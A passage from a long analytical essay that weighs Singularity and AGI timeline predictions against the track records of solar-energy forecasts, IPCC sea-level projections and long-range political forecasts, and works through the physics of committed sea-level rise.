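Kurzweil was right about much of the rest. In 2008, when solar panels cost $3.25 per watt, he and Google co-founder Larry Page predicted that solar energy would be cheaper than coal and oil within five years. It took longer, but prices soon fell steeply. PV Tech's *Could Kurzweil be right about solar, the Google of energy?* reports that the world's solar capacity rose from about 16 gigawatts in 2008 to 104 roughly five years later, slightly faster than doubling every two years. Since then solar has doubled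 about every three years. In 2025 it grew by 30%, its fastest rate in eight years, and met three-quarters of the rise in electricity demand. A government that had expected solar power to remain marginal would also have been badly wrong.

Morris contrasts Kurzweil with analysts who would extend solar's growth in a straight line, adding half a percentage point a year to reach 12% after 20 years. After nine years, in 2025, that line gives 6.5%. This is much closer to either measured share than Kurzweil's 45%, even though solar did grow exponentially.

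Kurzweil's law describes how much computing or electricity a dollar buys. He applied the same doubling to solar's share of all energy, which depends on much more than the price of panels. Evans and Nam report that electricity makes up about 22% of the energy that reaches users. Even if all of today's electricity came from the sun, the other 78% could not switch to solar until people replaced their vehicles, heating systems and factory equipment. This is another case of the slowest-step problem, because cheaper panels do little to speed up those replacements.

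When Feeney asked about political gridlock and consumer apathy, Kurzweil replied that they did not affect his law, since computing had grown steadily through two world wars and the Great Depression. He expected most of the world's energy to come from renewables in 15 or 20 years at the latest. Fifteen years later, fossil fuels still supply 86%. Over the past decade, the use of coal, oil and gas grew by 6%, 9% and 21%, even as solar grew fast. The climate depends on how much fossil fuel people burn, so that growth in solar has not yet made the forecasts of warming obsolete.

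The solar forecast may still come true late. If solar's share of all energy kept doubling every three years, it would reach 100% in about 2043, though growth would almost certainly slow before then. A delay that long would make little difference to some forecasts for 2100, but it would matter a great deal to someone who had decided in 2007 that no further effort was needed.

### Singularity dates that have passed

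Von Foerster's population formula failed decades before its end date, and several predicted dates for superhuman machines have passed. Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast 2010, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. In 1996 Yudkowsky calculated a Singularity in 2021 by combining hardware growth with a simple model of machines improving their own hardware, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a personal website, contains a "gut-feeling estimate" made around 1998 that the necessary technology would exist between late 2010 and late 2014. Its owner observed that people tend to move their dates later as time passes.

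In 2000, Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which planned to bring about the Singularity with its own AI. Its early best guess was that this AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and said 2005 would be better, because he feared that someone would otherwise use nanotechnology to destroy humanity first. It is less fair to count these dates as failed predictions, as people sometimes do, because he wrote that the target was "not the most likely date". The institute missed its target, but the forecast that turned out wrong was the range of 2005 to 2020.

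A list of failed predictions like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because every predicted date that passes before a one-time event happens is wrong. If AGI arrived in 2029, the list in 2028 would look just as bad as if AGI were impossible. The failures are better evidence that people have been overconfident about their dates, especially when they gave a range of only a few years.

The list also leaves out people who expected a long wait. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, describes a survey of British and American participants published in 1973. Almost all of them expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years, and they were roughly divided between twenty years, fifty years and longer. Fifty years would have meant 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, so some of them may turn out to have been quite close.

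Vague wording makes it even harder to score old forecasts. Open Philanthropy, as the same funder was then called, found that many long-range forecasts were too imprecise to judge reliably. For example, if Altman is right that the Singularity has already begun, several people who predicted it for the 2020s can claim success, even though nothing has happened that would make a sea-level projection useless.

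### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Some sceptics think that people who predict the Singularity choose a date soon enough to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who predicted that minds would be copied into computers tended to expect it around their own seventieth birthdays. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, turned the idea into the "Maes–Garreau law", named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at about the latest date when they could still expect to be alive.

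In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the claim that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, usually the midpoint if the prediction was a range. The predictor's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) placed human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, compared with about 17% if the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of it. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the claim was false.

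Their test doesn't rule out a looser version, in which people prefer dates within their lifetimes. That version is hard to test because a young researcher who predicts AI in twenty years will usually expect to live to see it, whatever their reasons for choosing that date. It's also easy to fit the claim to individuals afterwards. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029, which fits the law fairly well. He would be 97 in 2045, which doesn't fit unless one counts the life extension he also predicts.

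Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that experts knew little more than anyone else about the date, and that people should be much less certain about all such forecasts.

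Several of the best-known dates fit the joke. Moravec's was 22 years away when he gave it, and Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away when he published *The Singularity Is Near*. The midpoint of Vinge's range was also 24 years away when he gave it in 1993. Many current forecasts don't fit because their dates are nearer. Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Metaculus forecasters expect something like AGI in 2032, so it will soon be clear whether they were wrong. Nearer dates don't make these forecasts right, but they do depart from the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found.

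Armstrong and Sotala also suggest why some technologies are easier to date than others. They distinguish "grind", meaning progress that needs only enough work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. People can often estimate fairly well how long grind will take. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Predictions of AI based on the growth of computing power assume that it needs only grind, but few of the predictors in the database had shown that no new insight was needed. The success of large AI models since then suggests that grind could achieve more than many people expected. It is still unclear whether it can also produce the research judgement that METR found lacking.

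### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI specialist said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by the end of that year at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%.

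These misses fit the institute's suspicion that its experts are still too cautious. Similarly, Cotra forecast METR's time horizons in January 2026, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics, where expecting less change than the news suggests usually makes forecasts more accurate. The same habit works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. If a time horizon doubles every four months, a forecast that assumes it doubles every eight will be too low by a factor of nearly three after one year and eight after two.

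Anyone who rejects a date of 2030 because of the failed predictions of the 1990s should give these errors at least as much weight. They are more recent, and they concern the kind of AI that companies are now building. Together, the two sets of errors are a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions, not to move every forecast later.

But doing well on a test is different from changing the economy. Solar analysts could have greatly underestimated the number of panels and still been right that fossil fuels would supply most of the world's energy in 2025. Similarly, an expert could underestimate how soon AI would win mathematics medals and still be right about how long rebuilding a power grid will take.

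### Thirty years of sea-level projections

In 1996 the IPCC projected that sea level would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. It actually rose by 9 centimetres, according to a 2025 comparison by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues, described in Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. Satellites had only begun measuring ocean height accurately in the early 1990s, so the projection did not depend on the record later used to test it.

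The IPCC's projection was also more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation would have been. In 1996 the IPCC estimated that the sea had risen by 10 to 25 centimetres over the previous hundred years. Continuing at that pace would have added between 3 and 7.5 centimetres in 30 years. The IPCC expected the rise to speed up, and NASA researchers reported in 2024 that the annual rate had doubled since the satellite record began. Kurzweil's complaint about "linear thinking" therefore doesn't apply to the physics in this projection, though it could still apply to what the IPCC assumed people would do.

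The IPCC projected the total rise more accurately than its components. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, although the whole projection was only about 1 centimetre too low. It must therefore have overestimated other contributions, such as the expansion of warming seawater, by at least a centimetre or so, which partly offset the error. In 1996 scientists knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and ice from Greenland has also flowed into the sea faster than they expected.

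"Spot on" is therefore generous. An error of 2 centimetres hardly matters to a coastal town today, but the ice sheets contain enough water to raise the sea by many metres. Törnqvist and Dangendorf's comparison is good evidence that scientists understood decades ago how the ocean warms and expands, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how the ice will behave in 2090.

Newer projections are more detailed but have had less time to be tested, so trust in the current models rests partly on the success of their much cruder predecessors. In *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, Wang, Church and colleagues (2021) could compare two later IPCC reports only with observations from 2007 to 2018, a period so short that natural ups and downs make a change in the trend hard to detect. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and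 observations*, Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) point out that the latest set of climate model runs has hardly been tested, because its projections start around 2020.

### Slow changes in world politics

Sea level is governed by physics, but slow trends such as population ageing and public debt depend on people's decisions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is best known for showing how poorly political experts often predict events a few years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits forecasts he collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 also the chance that particular borders would change over the same periods.

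Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Subject | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
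| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists did better than the other forecasters, but the border specialists did not. Over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists also easily beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to give every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Forecasts on both subjects became less accurate further into the future, but the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders.

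So it's possible to forecast some slow political changes 25 years ahead with skill. But the study was small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had to answer quickly. Only three of the listed countries became declared nuclear powers, so a few events produced most of the difference between good and bad forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen subjects that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. They write that they were surprised to find anything worth publishing.

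They then asked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Knowing which governments wanted a bomb would have been little help after such a war had transformed the world. People who expect a Singularity similarly argue that knowledge of slow trends will be little help after it.

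### Where the comparison is unfair

Comparing Kurzweil's solar forecast with the IPCC's sea-level projection is unfair to Kurzweil in some ways. It sets one man's boldest claim against the central estimate of a large panel of scientists. The ocean also responds slowly to warming, so sea level 30 years ahead is easier to predict than the number of solar panels people will buy. A fairer example from technology would be the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled roughly on schedule for decades.

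The IPCC's sea-level projection did well over 30 years in which no machine surpassed human intelligence and nobody rebuilt the world's energy system in a few years, so its record doesn't test the claim that the Singularity would make such projections useless. Its success is a good reason to rely on projections of this kind if the Singularity doesn't come, but it can't show how likely the Singularity is.

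The solar forecast is more relevant to premise 3, that the world changes radically within years of superhuman AI. Solar power became cheap and grew exponentially, as Kurzweil predicted, but after 18 years it supplied less than 2% of the world's energy. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 should therefore allow for a long delay before it changes how much coal people burn. Superhuman AI might shorten that delay by designing better equipment and running the factories, but a growth curve for AI doesn't show this, so it needs a separate argument.

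Even an unlikely upheaval matters over a long enough period. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for the chance that an event happens at least once in T years if its chance each year is f:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^T

They apply it to nuclear war and note that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. If the chance of a Singularity were only 1% a year from 2027 and stayed constant, the chance of one by the end of 2100 would be just over half. This would be true even if sea-level projections to 2100 had an excellent record. But the sea might still rise much as projected after a Singularity.

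## What it would mean for other forecasts to become irrelevant

People who say that a Singularity would make a forecast irrelevant can mean any of four things:

1. nobody can predict the outcome any more;
2. the problem becomes easy to solve;
3. something with larger stakes overshadows it;
4. the forecast's assumptions about people and the economy become false.

A forecast can be irrelevant in one of these senses but not in the others. If everyone died in 2035, a forecast of sea level in 2100 could still be correct even though it would matter to nobody.

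### The outcome becomes unpredictable

The idea that prediction stops at the Singularity comes mainly from Vinge. He wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers used to set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" because even their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. He called the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", because he thought life under superhuman intelligence would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. That would make it hard to write fiction about life after the Singularity, but would not obviously make it hard to forecast how glaciers will change.

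Five years later the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, asked 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge noticed that they most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, separated three claims that people often treated as one: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what follows. He thought the first two could be true and the third false. For example, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents to behave in some of the ways economists would predict. People will also build or become the first superintelligence, so they may be able to influence its values, which would then shape the world. The prediction about space is a bold guess.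 Bostrom also argued, without relying on it, that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, there would be no reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell where any present action would lead.

Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand people. He thought goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, while people have language and general concepts, so someone could explain a more capable mind to them, at least in outline. He expected the future to be gradually harder to foresee further out, as it always has been, with no sharp cutoff. The programmer Hal Finney added that even insects predict people fairly well in the few ways that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which sometimes saves them from collectors, and lice have long thrived on humans.

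Vinge softened his claim, saying that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, although his intuition still favoured the stronger version. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The milder claim is much easier to believe, but it isn't a reason to discard a sea-level projection.

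A correspondent of Hanson's had defended something closer to the literal claim that July. He held that if 2098 comes after the Singularity, a forecast about it made in 1998 would be essentially no more accurate than one made in 1898, because one could safely exclude only what breaks the laws of physics. Hanson replied that a forecast is better if it gives a higher probability to what then happens, even if it can't safely exclude anything. A forecaster in 1998 had a hundred more years of tide measurements than one in 1898, and those help unless the Singularity destroys every connection between the ocean before and after it.

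Bostrom also pointed out in 1997 that if the Singularity is defined as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it happens depends on who is predicting. For example, an oceanographer and a stock trader could reach that point decades apart.

### The problem becomes easy to solve

The 2007 blogger claimed both that nobody can foresee anything after the Singularity and that climate change will then be trivial to fix. These claims are inconsistent because the second is a forecast about the world after the Singularity.

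The two claims can also have opposite effects on expected damage. An easy fix lowers it, whereas unpredictability alone widens the range of outcomes in both directions, which can raise expected damage. For example, if damage grows with the square of the rise in sea level, the expected damage from an even chance of no rise or a rise of 120 centimetres is twice that from a certain rise of 60 centimetres.

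A more modest version avoids the contradiction. Vinge suggested in his 1998 replies that after the Singularity, any goal that people can state and measure objectively might be attainable, though he accepted that another participant had found exceptions. A target level of carbon dioxide in the air is such a goal, so perhaps a forecaster can predict what a later civilisation will be able to do without predicting what it will choose to do. But to claim that it will fix the climate, the forecaster must also assume that whoever is in control will want to fix it and will act in time. On Bostrom's account, that depends on the values of the first superintelligence, which no one can infer from a growth curve.

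### Two branches and several missing ones

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, gave a careful version of the argument that combines disaster and rescue. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Most of the severe damage from climate change comes after 2050, and perhaps nearer 2070 or later.
2. By then people will probably have built AGI, powerful nanotechnology or very flexible synthetic biology.
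3. Either those technologies go badly wrong, or they let people set the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to whatever level they like.
4. So warming threatens civilisation's survival only if technology doesn't change much.

The argument doesn't require a Singularity by 2030, since AGI in 2045 would be enough. It also doesn't claim that climate forecasts are worthless. The commenter expected climate change to cause catastrophic damage in the coming decades, but not to end civilisation. He thought slow technological progress had a "non-trivial probability", so people should plan for it too. He supported cutting emissions while putting his own charitable effort elsewhere.

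The argument's weakest step is assuming that only two outcomes are possible. Technologies can go badly wrong without killing everyone. The survivors of an engineered pandemic or a war between AI-equipped states would still face rising seas, and they would have less money to build sea walls.

Controlling carbon dioxide would also take a lot of physical work. Removing 100 parts per million from the air, about two-thirds of what people have added, means capturing around 780 billion tonnes, and more in practice because the oceans would release some of what they have absorbed. At 8 gigajoules per tonne, roughly what today's capture machines use, this would take about ten years of the world's energy supply. An economy fourteen times as large as today's could manage that fairly easily, but one in which AI had transformed only office work could not.

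A LessWrong writer who compared the likely dates of AGI and climate tipping points listed several more possibilities. AGI may come late. The Metaculus forecast used in the comparison had a median of 2033 but gave a one-in-four chance of a date after 2045. Governments may hold back AI development. AGI may also arrive on time but not be revolutionary, so that climate change remains hard to solve.

AGI may make climate change worse. Richer people fly more, eat more meat and buy more goods, and emissions from aircraft, livestock and heavy industry are hard to cut. If the economy grew by 30% a year for ten years, emissions per unit of output would have to fall by about 93% to keep total emissions from rising. Cheap clean energy might achieve that, but if it came late, the extra warming could set off changes that later technology couldn't reverse.

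The same writer describes a fix for global warming that could fail. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth quickly and cheaply, but someone would have to keep replacing them. If people relied on them for thirty years while carbon dioxide accumulated, and a war then stopped the programme, temperatures would rise sharply. In 2060 the problem might look solved, and a projection that ignored the particles might look wrong, but only while the particles were still being replaced.

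The LessWrong writer still thinks AI safety deserves priority, and finds it hard to imagine a functioning society in 2100 with useless robots. That seems reasonable, but the missing scenarios can matter even if they are unlikely. A combined probability of even one in four would be far too high for anyone managing a coast to ignore.

### How quickly the world adopts AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AGI won't be revolutionary. They describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. They think it is important, but that its effects come when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it.

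In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and society. He compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners who just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after they had reorganised their factories around electric power.

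In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same limits would hold even if AI improved itself, because they lie outside the AI, in things like laws and the difficulty of getting agencies to cooperate. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. When people ask them what 2027 will look like, they say it will look much like 2025.

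The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but according to one study the group cites, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. AI companies adopt AI even faster because they face little regulation and know how to use it. In the group's scenario, those companies reach superintelligence first and then use it to remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

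This answer works well for doctors and very well for AI companies, but less well for energy. An engineer can't replace a power station the way a doctor can consult a chatbot, without telling their employer. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where adoption means building robots and refitting factories, though it thinks superintelligence would get past them. For the climate, the disagreement is over whether getting past them would take five years or fifty, and the adoption of chatbots doesn't settle that.

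Slow adoption could also delay AI's benefits more than its harms. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker who misuses AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The harm could therefore come long before the carbon-capture plants are built, and in the meantime the projected warming would continue and people would be less able to cope with it.

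But slow adoption does not guarantee that forecasts to 2100 will stay relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict that far ahead. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but would have wasted time trying to predict computers. Their view gives much more reason to trust assumptions about the economy of the 2030s than assumptions about the 2090s.

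### Larger stakes overshadow the problem

A person can accept a forecast completely and still think that something else matters more. Bostrom argues along these lines in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. He says the possibility of machines outsmarting people within fifty years deserves serious attention because the chance is substantial and the consequences would be immense. His argument does not imply that other forecasts are wrong or that they deserve no attention.

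AI's larger stakes count against working on sea level only where the two problems compete for the same money or people. They compete when a young researcher chooses a career, or when a donor can fund only one cause. But a coastal engineering department can't do much about superintelligence, and ignoring sea-level projections wouldn't make AI any safer. It also matters how much an extra person or dollar would achieve on each problem, since extra money may do little good even on the larger one.

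In casual argument, people seem to confuse this meaning easily with the others, and go from "there are bigger things to worry about" to "the forecast is wrong". Only the first claim follows from the size of the stakes.

### The forecast's assumptions become false

Climate scientists mostly publish projections, which depend on stated assumptions, rather than forecasts. They take a path of future emissions and calculate the warming and sea-level rise that would result. To turn these projections into a forecast, someone has to say how likely each path is:

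expected rise = p₁·r₁ + p₂·r₂ + p₃·r₃

Here each r is the rise projected for one path and each p is that path's probability. Suppose three paths have projected rises of 40, 60 and 80 centimetres and probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The expected rise is then 58 centimetres.

Now suppose someone sees a one-in-four chance of a Singularity that brings very cheap carbon capture and limits the rise to 35 centimetres. The forecast falls to about 52 centimetres (0.75 × 58 + 0.25 × 35). The three projections don't change, because they never included a claim about which path people would take. The list of paths is incomplete, and needs another one for the Singularity.

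A projection may be useless on its own if its assumptions have no chance of coming true, but the difference between two projections can still show how much a given cut in emissions would help. If people cooled the Earth with reflective particles or found a way to hold an ice sheet in place, however, the same emissions would lead to a different sea-level rise, and scientists would have to redo the calculation.

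This meaning gives the best reason of the four to change a long-range forecast, because AI could upset assumptions about growth, energy and population. It supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

### Four statements about the future

How much a Singularity could upset a forecast depends more on how much people can change the outcome, and how quickly, than on how far ahead the forecast extends. The table gives four examples, starting with the forecast least likely to be upset.

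| Statement | What would have to change | How far a Singularity could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| The date of an eclipse in 2100 | The motion of the Moon or the Earth | Hardly at all |
| Sea level in 2100 | Emissions, or the ocean and ice directly | Partly, with long delays |
| World population in 2100 | Births and deaths | Greatly, and downwards within years |
| A country's debt in 2050 | Growth, interest rates, taxes or spending | Almost completely, within years |

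Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse on 4 September 2100. Hanson's correspondent couldn't have safely ruled out someone moving the Moon before then, because that wouldn't break any law of physics. But it would take an enormous effort for no obvious purpose, so it makes sense to keep the forecast.

Sea-level forecasts come next, because people can influence sea level but the ocean and ice respond slowly. Population forecasts are more vulnerable, because a catastrophe could reduce the population to almost nothing in a year. Growth is slower because each additional person has to be born. If nobody died after 2035 and births stayed at about 130 million a year, there would be roughly 17 billion people in 2100, compared with a little over 10 billion in the United Nations projection. If people could copy their minds into computers, it would also be unclear whom to count.

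The debt forecast looks only 24 years ahead, yet it is the most fragile of the four. Take a country whose debt equals 120% of its yearly output in 2035. Each year the ratio changes like this:

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + deficit before interest

If the interest rate equals the growth rate and the deficit before interest is 2% of output, debt reaches 150% of output in 2050. If growth jumps to 30% while the interest rate stays at 4%, debt falls to about 14% of output. But growth that fast would probably raise interest rates too, and if they also reached 30%, debt would again be 150% of output. And if AI replaced so many workers that revenue from wage taxes collapsed, pushing the deficit to 10% of output, debt would be 270% of output.

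## Sea-level rise as a test of the argument

A Singularity in 2030 would give superhuman machines, or people using them, seventy years to change the sea level of 2100. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast the ocean and ice respond, and on how much water, heat or carbon dioxide they would have to move.

### Why the sea rises slowly

Seawater expands when it warms. A layer 1,000 metres deep becomes roughly 20 centimetres deeper for each degree Celsius of warming. Warming also adds water to the ocean because ice on land melts or slides into it. Shah (2026) reports in *Sea level rising faster as ocean warming doubles global rate* that researchers who reconstructed the rise from 1960 to 2023 attribute 43% of it to expansion, 27% to mountain glaciers, 15% to the Greenland ice sheet, 12% to the Antarctic ice sheet, and the other 3% to a fall in the amount of water held on land.

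Warm air heats the ocean's surface quickly, but the heat takes centuries to spread through the deep water. The large ice sheets also take centuries or longer to adjust. In *The inevitability of sea level rise*, a guest post on the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Levermann (2013) adds that carbon dioxide keeps the air warm for many centuries after people emit it, unless they remove it. The sea would therefore keep rising long after emissions stopped.

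### The present rate and the projections

The sea rose by 23 centimetres between 1901 and 2025, an average of about 1.8 millimetres a year, according to Qubit's *Az emberiség súlyos környezeti katasztrófákra számíthat az EU klímamegfigyelő szervezete szerint* (2026). Business Today's *‘Transforming before our eyes’* puts the rate for 2012 to 2025 at 4.2 millimetres a year, more than twice that average.

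The IPCC projects sea-level rise for several emissions scenarios. The table shows the likely ranges (those with a probability of at least 66%) for the lowest and highest scenarios, relative to the average sea level from 1995 to 2014.

| Year | Very low emissions | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15 to 23 cm | 20 to 29 cm |
| 2100 | 28 to 55 cm | 63 cm to about 1 m |

The European Environment Agency's *Observed and projected change in global mean sea level* puts warming late this century at 1.0 to 1.8 °C on the lowest emissions path and 3.3 to 5.7 °C on the highest, a path that requires an economy built around fossil fuels. Yet the midpoints of the two sea-level ranges are only about 5 centimetres apart in 2050, compared with about 40 centimetres in 2100.

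The sea has risen about 4 millimetres a year since 2005, the middle of the baseline period, so about 8 centimetres of the rise in the table has already happened. If it kept rising at 4.2 millimetres a year without accelerating, the total would reach about 19 centimetres in 2050 and 40 in 2100. The 2100 figure is close to the middle of the range for very low emissions, so even that path would do little more than stop the rise from accelerating.

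### Committed rise

Committed sea-level rise is the rise that past warming will cause over centuries. Levermann, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *The multimillennial sea-level commitment of global warming*, used physical models of the ocean, glaciers and ice sheets to estimate that each degree of warming above the pre-industrial level eventually raises the sea by about 2.3 metres. Antarctica contributes about 1.2 metres of this and the expansion of seawater about 0.4. Mountain glaciers contribute less per degree as warming increases, because they hold a limited amount of ice, but larger losses from Greenland more than offset this.

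*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025. At about 2.3 metres of eventual sea-level rise per degree, that warming commits the sea to rising about 3.2 metres, less than a tenth of which has happened so far. Warming is also increasing by 0.27 °C a decade, so each year adds about 6 centimetres to the eventual rise, about fifteen times the rise that tide gauges and satellites record in that year.

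Levermann wrote that nobody knew how fast the 3.2 metres of committed rise would come, only that it would take no longer than 2,000 years. The figure assumes that temperatures stay high for all that time. In the Potsdam Institute's *Each degree of global warming might ultimately raise global sea levels*, he says that people cannot avoid a continuous rise "unless global temperatures go down again". A Singularity might lead to lower temperatures, in which case the projection would no longer hold.

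A newer study comes close to testing a Singularity in 2030 directly. In *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues estimated how high the sea would stand in 2300 if all greenhouse gas emissions stopped at the start of a given decade. The table gives their results for a world that roughly follows current climate policies until emissions stop, again relative to 1995–2014.

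| Emissions stop in | Median rise by 2300 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29 cm | 20 to 41 cm |
| 2030 | 37 cm | 25 to 52 cm |
| 2050 | 58 cm | 41 to 88 cm |
| 2070 | 84 cm | 57 to 138 cm |
| 2090 | 108 cm | 69 to 177 cm |

If superhuman machines ended all greenhouse gas emissions on the first day of 2030, the sea would, on these figures, still rise by nearly 30 centimetres from today's level by 2300. That is only about a third of the rise that would follow if emissions continued until 2090, and most of the difference would come after this century. The 2030 row would also roughly describe a Singularity that destroyed human industry.

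These medians may be too low. Nauels and colleagues note that another model gives higher results for low emissions, and the main disagreement is about ice. They estimate a total rise of about 44 centimetres by 2300 if warming is held to 1.5 °C. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* describes simulations in which Antarctica alone adds 1.03 metres by then at the same level of warming, though only 8 centimetres of that comes before 2100. Even if machines never surpass people, anyone who uses a forecast for 2300 has to allow for a disagreement this large.

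### Lifting the water out of the ocean

The most direct way to stop the rise is to remove water as fast as it arrives. One millimetre of sea level is about 360 cubic kilometres of water, which weighs about 360 billion tonnes. Offsetting a rise of 4 millimetres a year would mean removing about 1,440 billion tonnes every year and putting it where it could not run back.

One candidate is the top of the East Antarctic ice sheet, where the water would freeze. The ice there is up to 4,000 metres high, and the least energy that could lift a year's water to that height is:

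mass × gravity × height = 1.44 × 10^15 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 4,000 m ≈ 5.7 × 10^19 joules

That is 57 exajoules a year, or a constant 1.8 trillion watts. The world's energy supply is just over 600 exajoules a year, so the lifting would take nearly a tenth of it, before losses in pumps and pipes.

Frieler, Mengel and Levermann (2016), in *Delaying future sea-level rise by storing water in Antarctica*, calculated the power needed to pump enough ocean water onto the continent to offset a rise of 3 millimetres a year. Lifting the water would take 1.275 trillion watts, about 7% of the world's energy supply in 2012, and up to 2.3 trillion with optimistic assumptions about the pumping. Scaled up to 4 millimetres, the higher figure is about 3.1 trillion watts, or 16% of today's supply. The flow for 3 millimetres would need ninety pumping stations as large as the biggest one then under construction in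 New Orleans. Antarctica has enough wind to power the lifting, but this would take 850,000 turbines of 1.5 megawatts each, all running at full capacity.

They mainly wanted to know how long the added ice would stay. They simulated adding ice for a hundred years and then followed the ice sheet for another thousand. The extra weight sends a slow wave through the ice and pushes other ice into the sea long before the added ice could reach the coast. If people put the water 200 kilometres inland, the sheet loses 10 to 15% of the added amount within the first century and most of it within the following thousand years. To keep at least 80% for a thousand years, people would have to pump the water at least 700 kilometres inland.

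Energy would be a much smaller problem after a Singularity. If energy use grew by 30% a year from 2030, lifting 4 millimetres of sea level onto Antarctica each year would take less than 1% of the supply by 2040. But the countries that have agreed to protect Antarctica might still refuse to allow the project, and Frieler and colleagues say nobody knows how a layer of salty ice would affect the flow of an ice sheet. Freezing the water would also release about 10 trillion watts of heat over the continent, several times the energy used to lift it.

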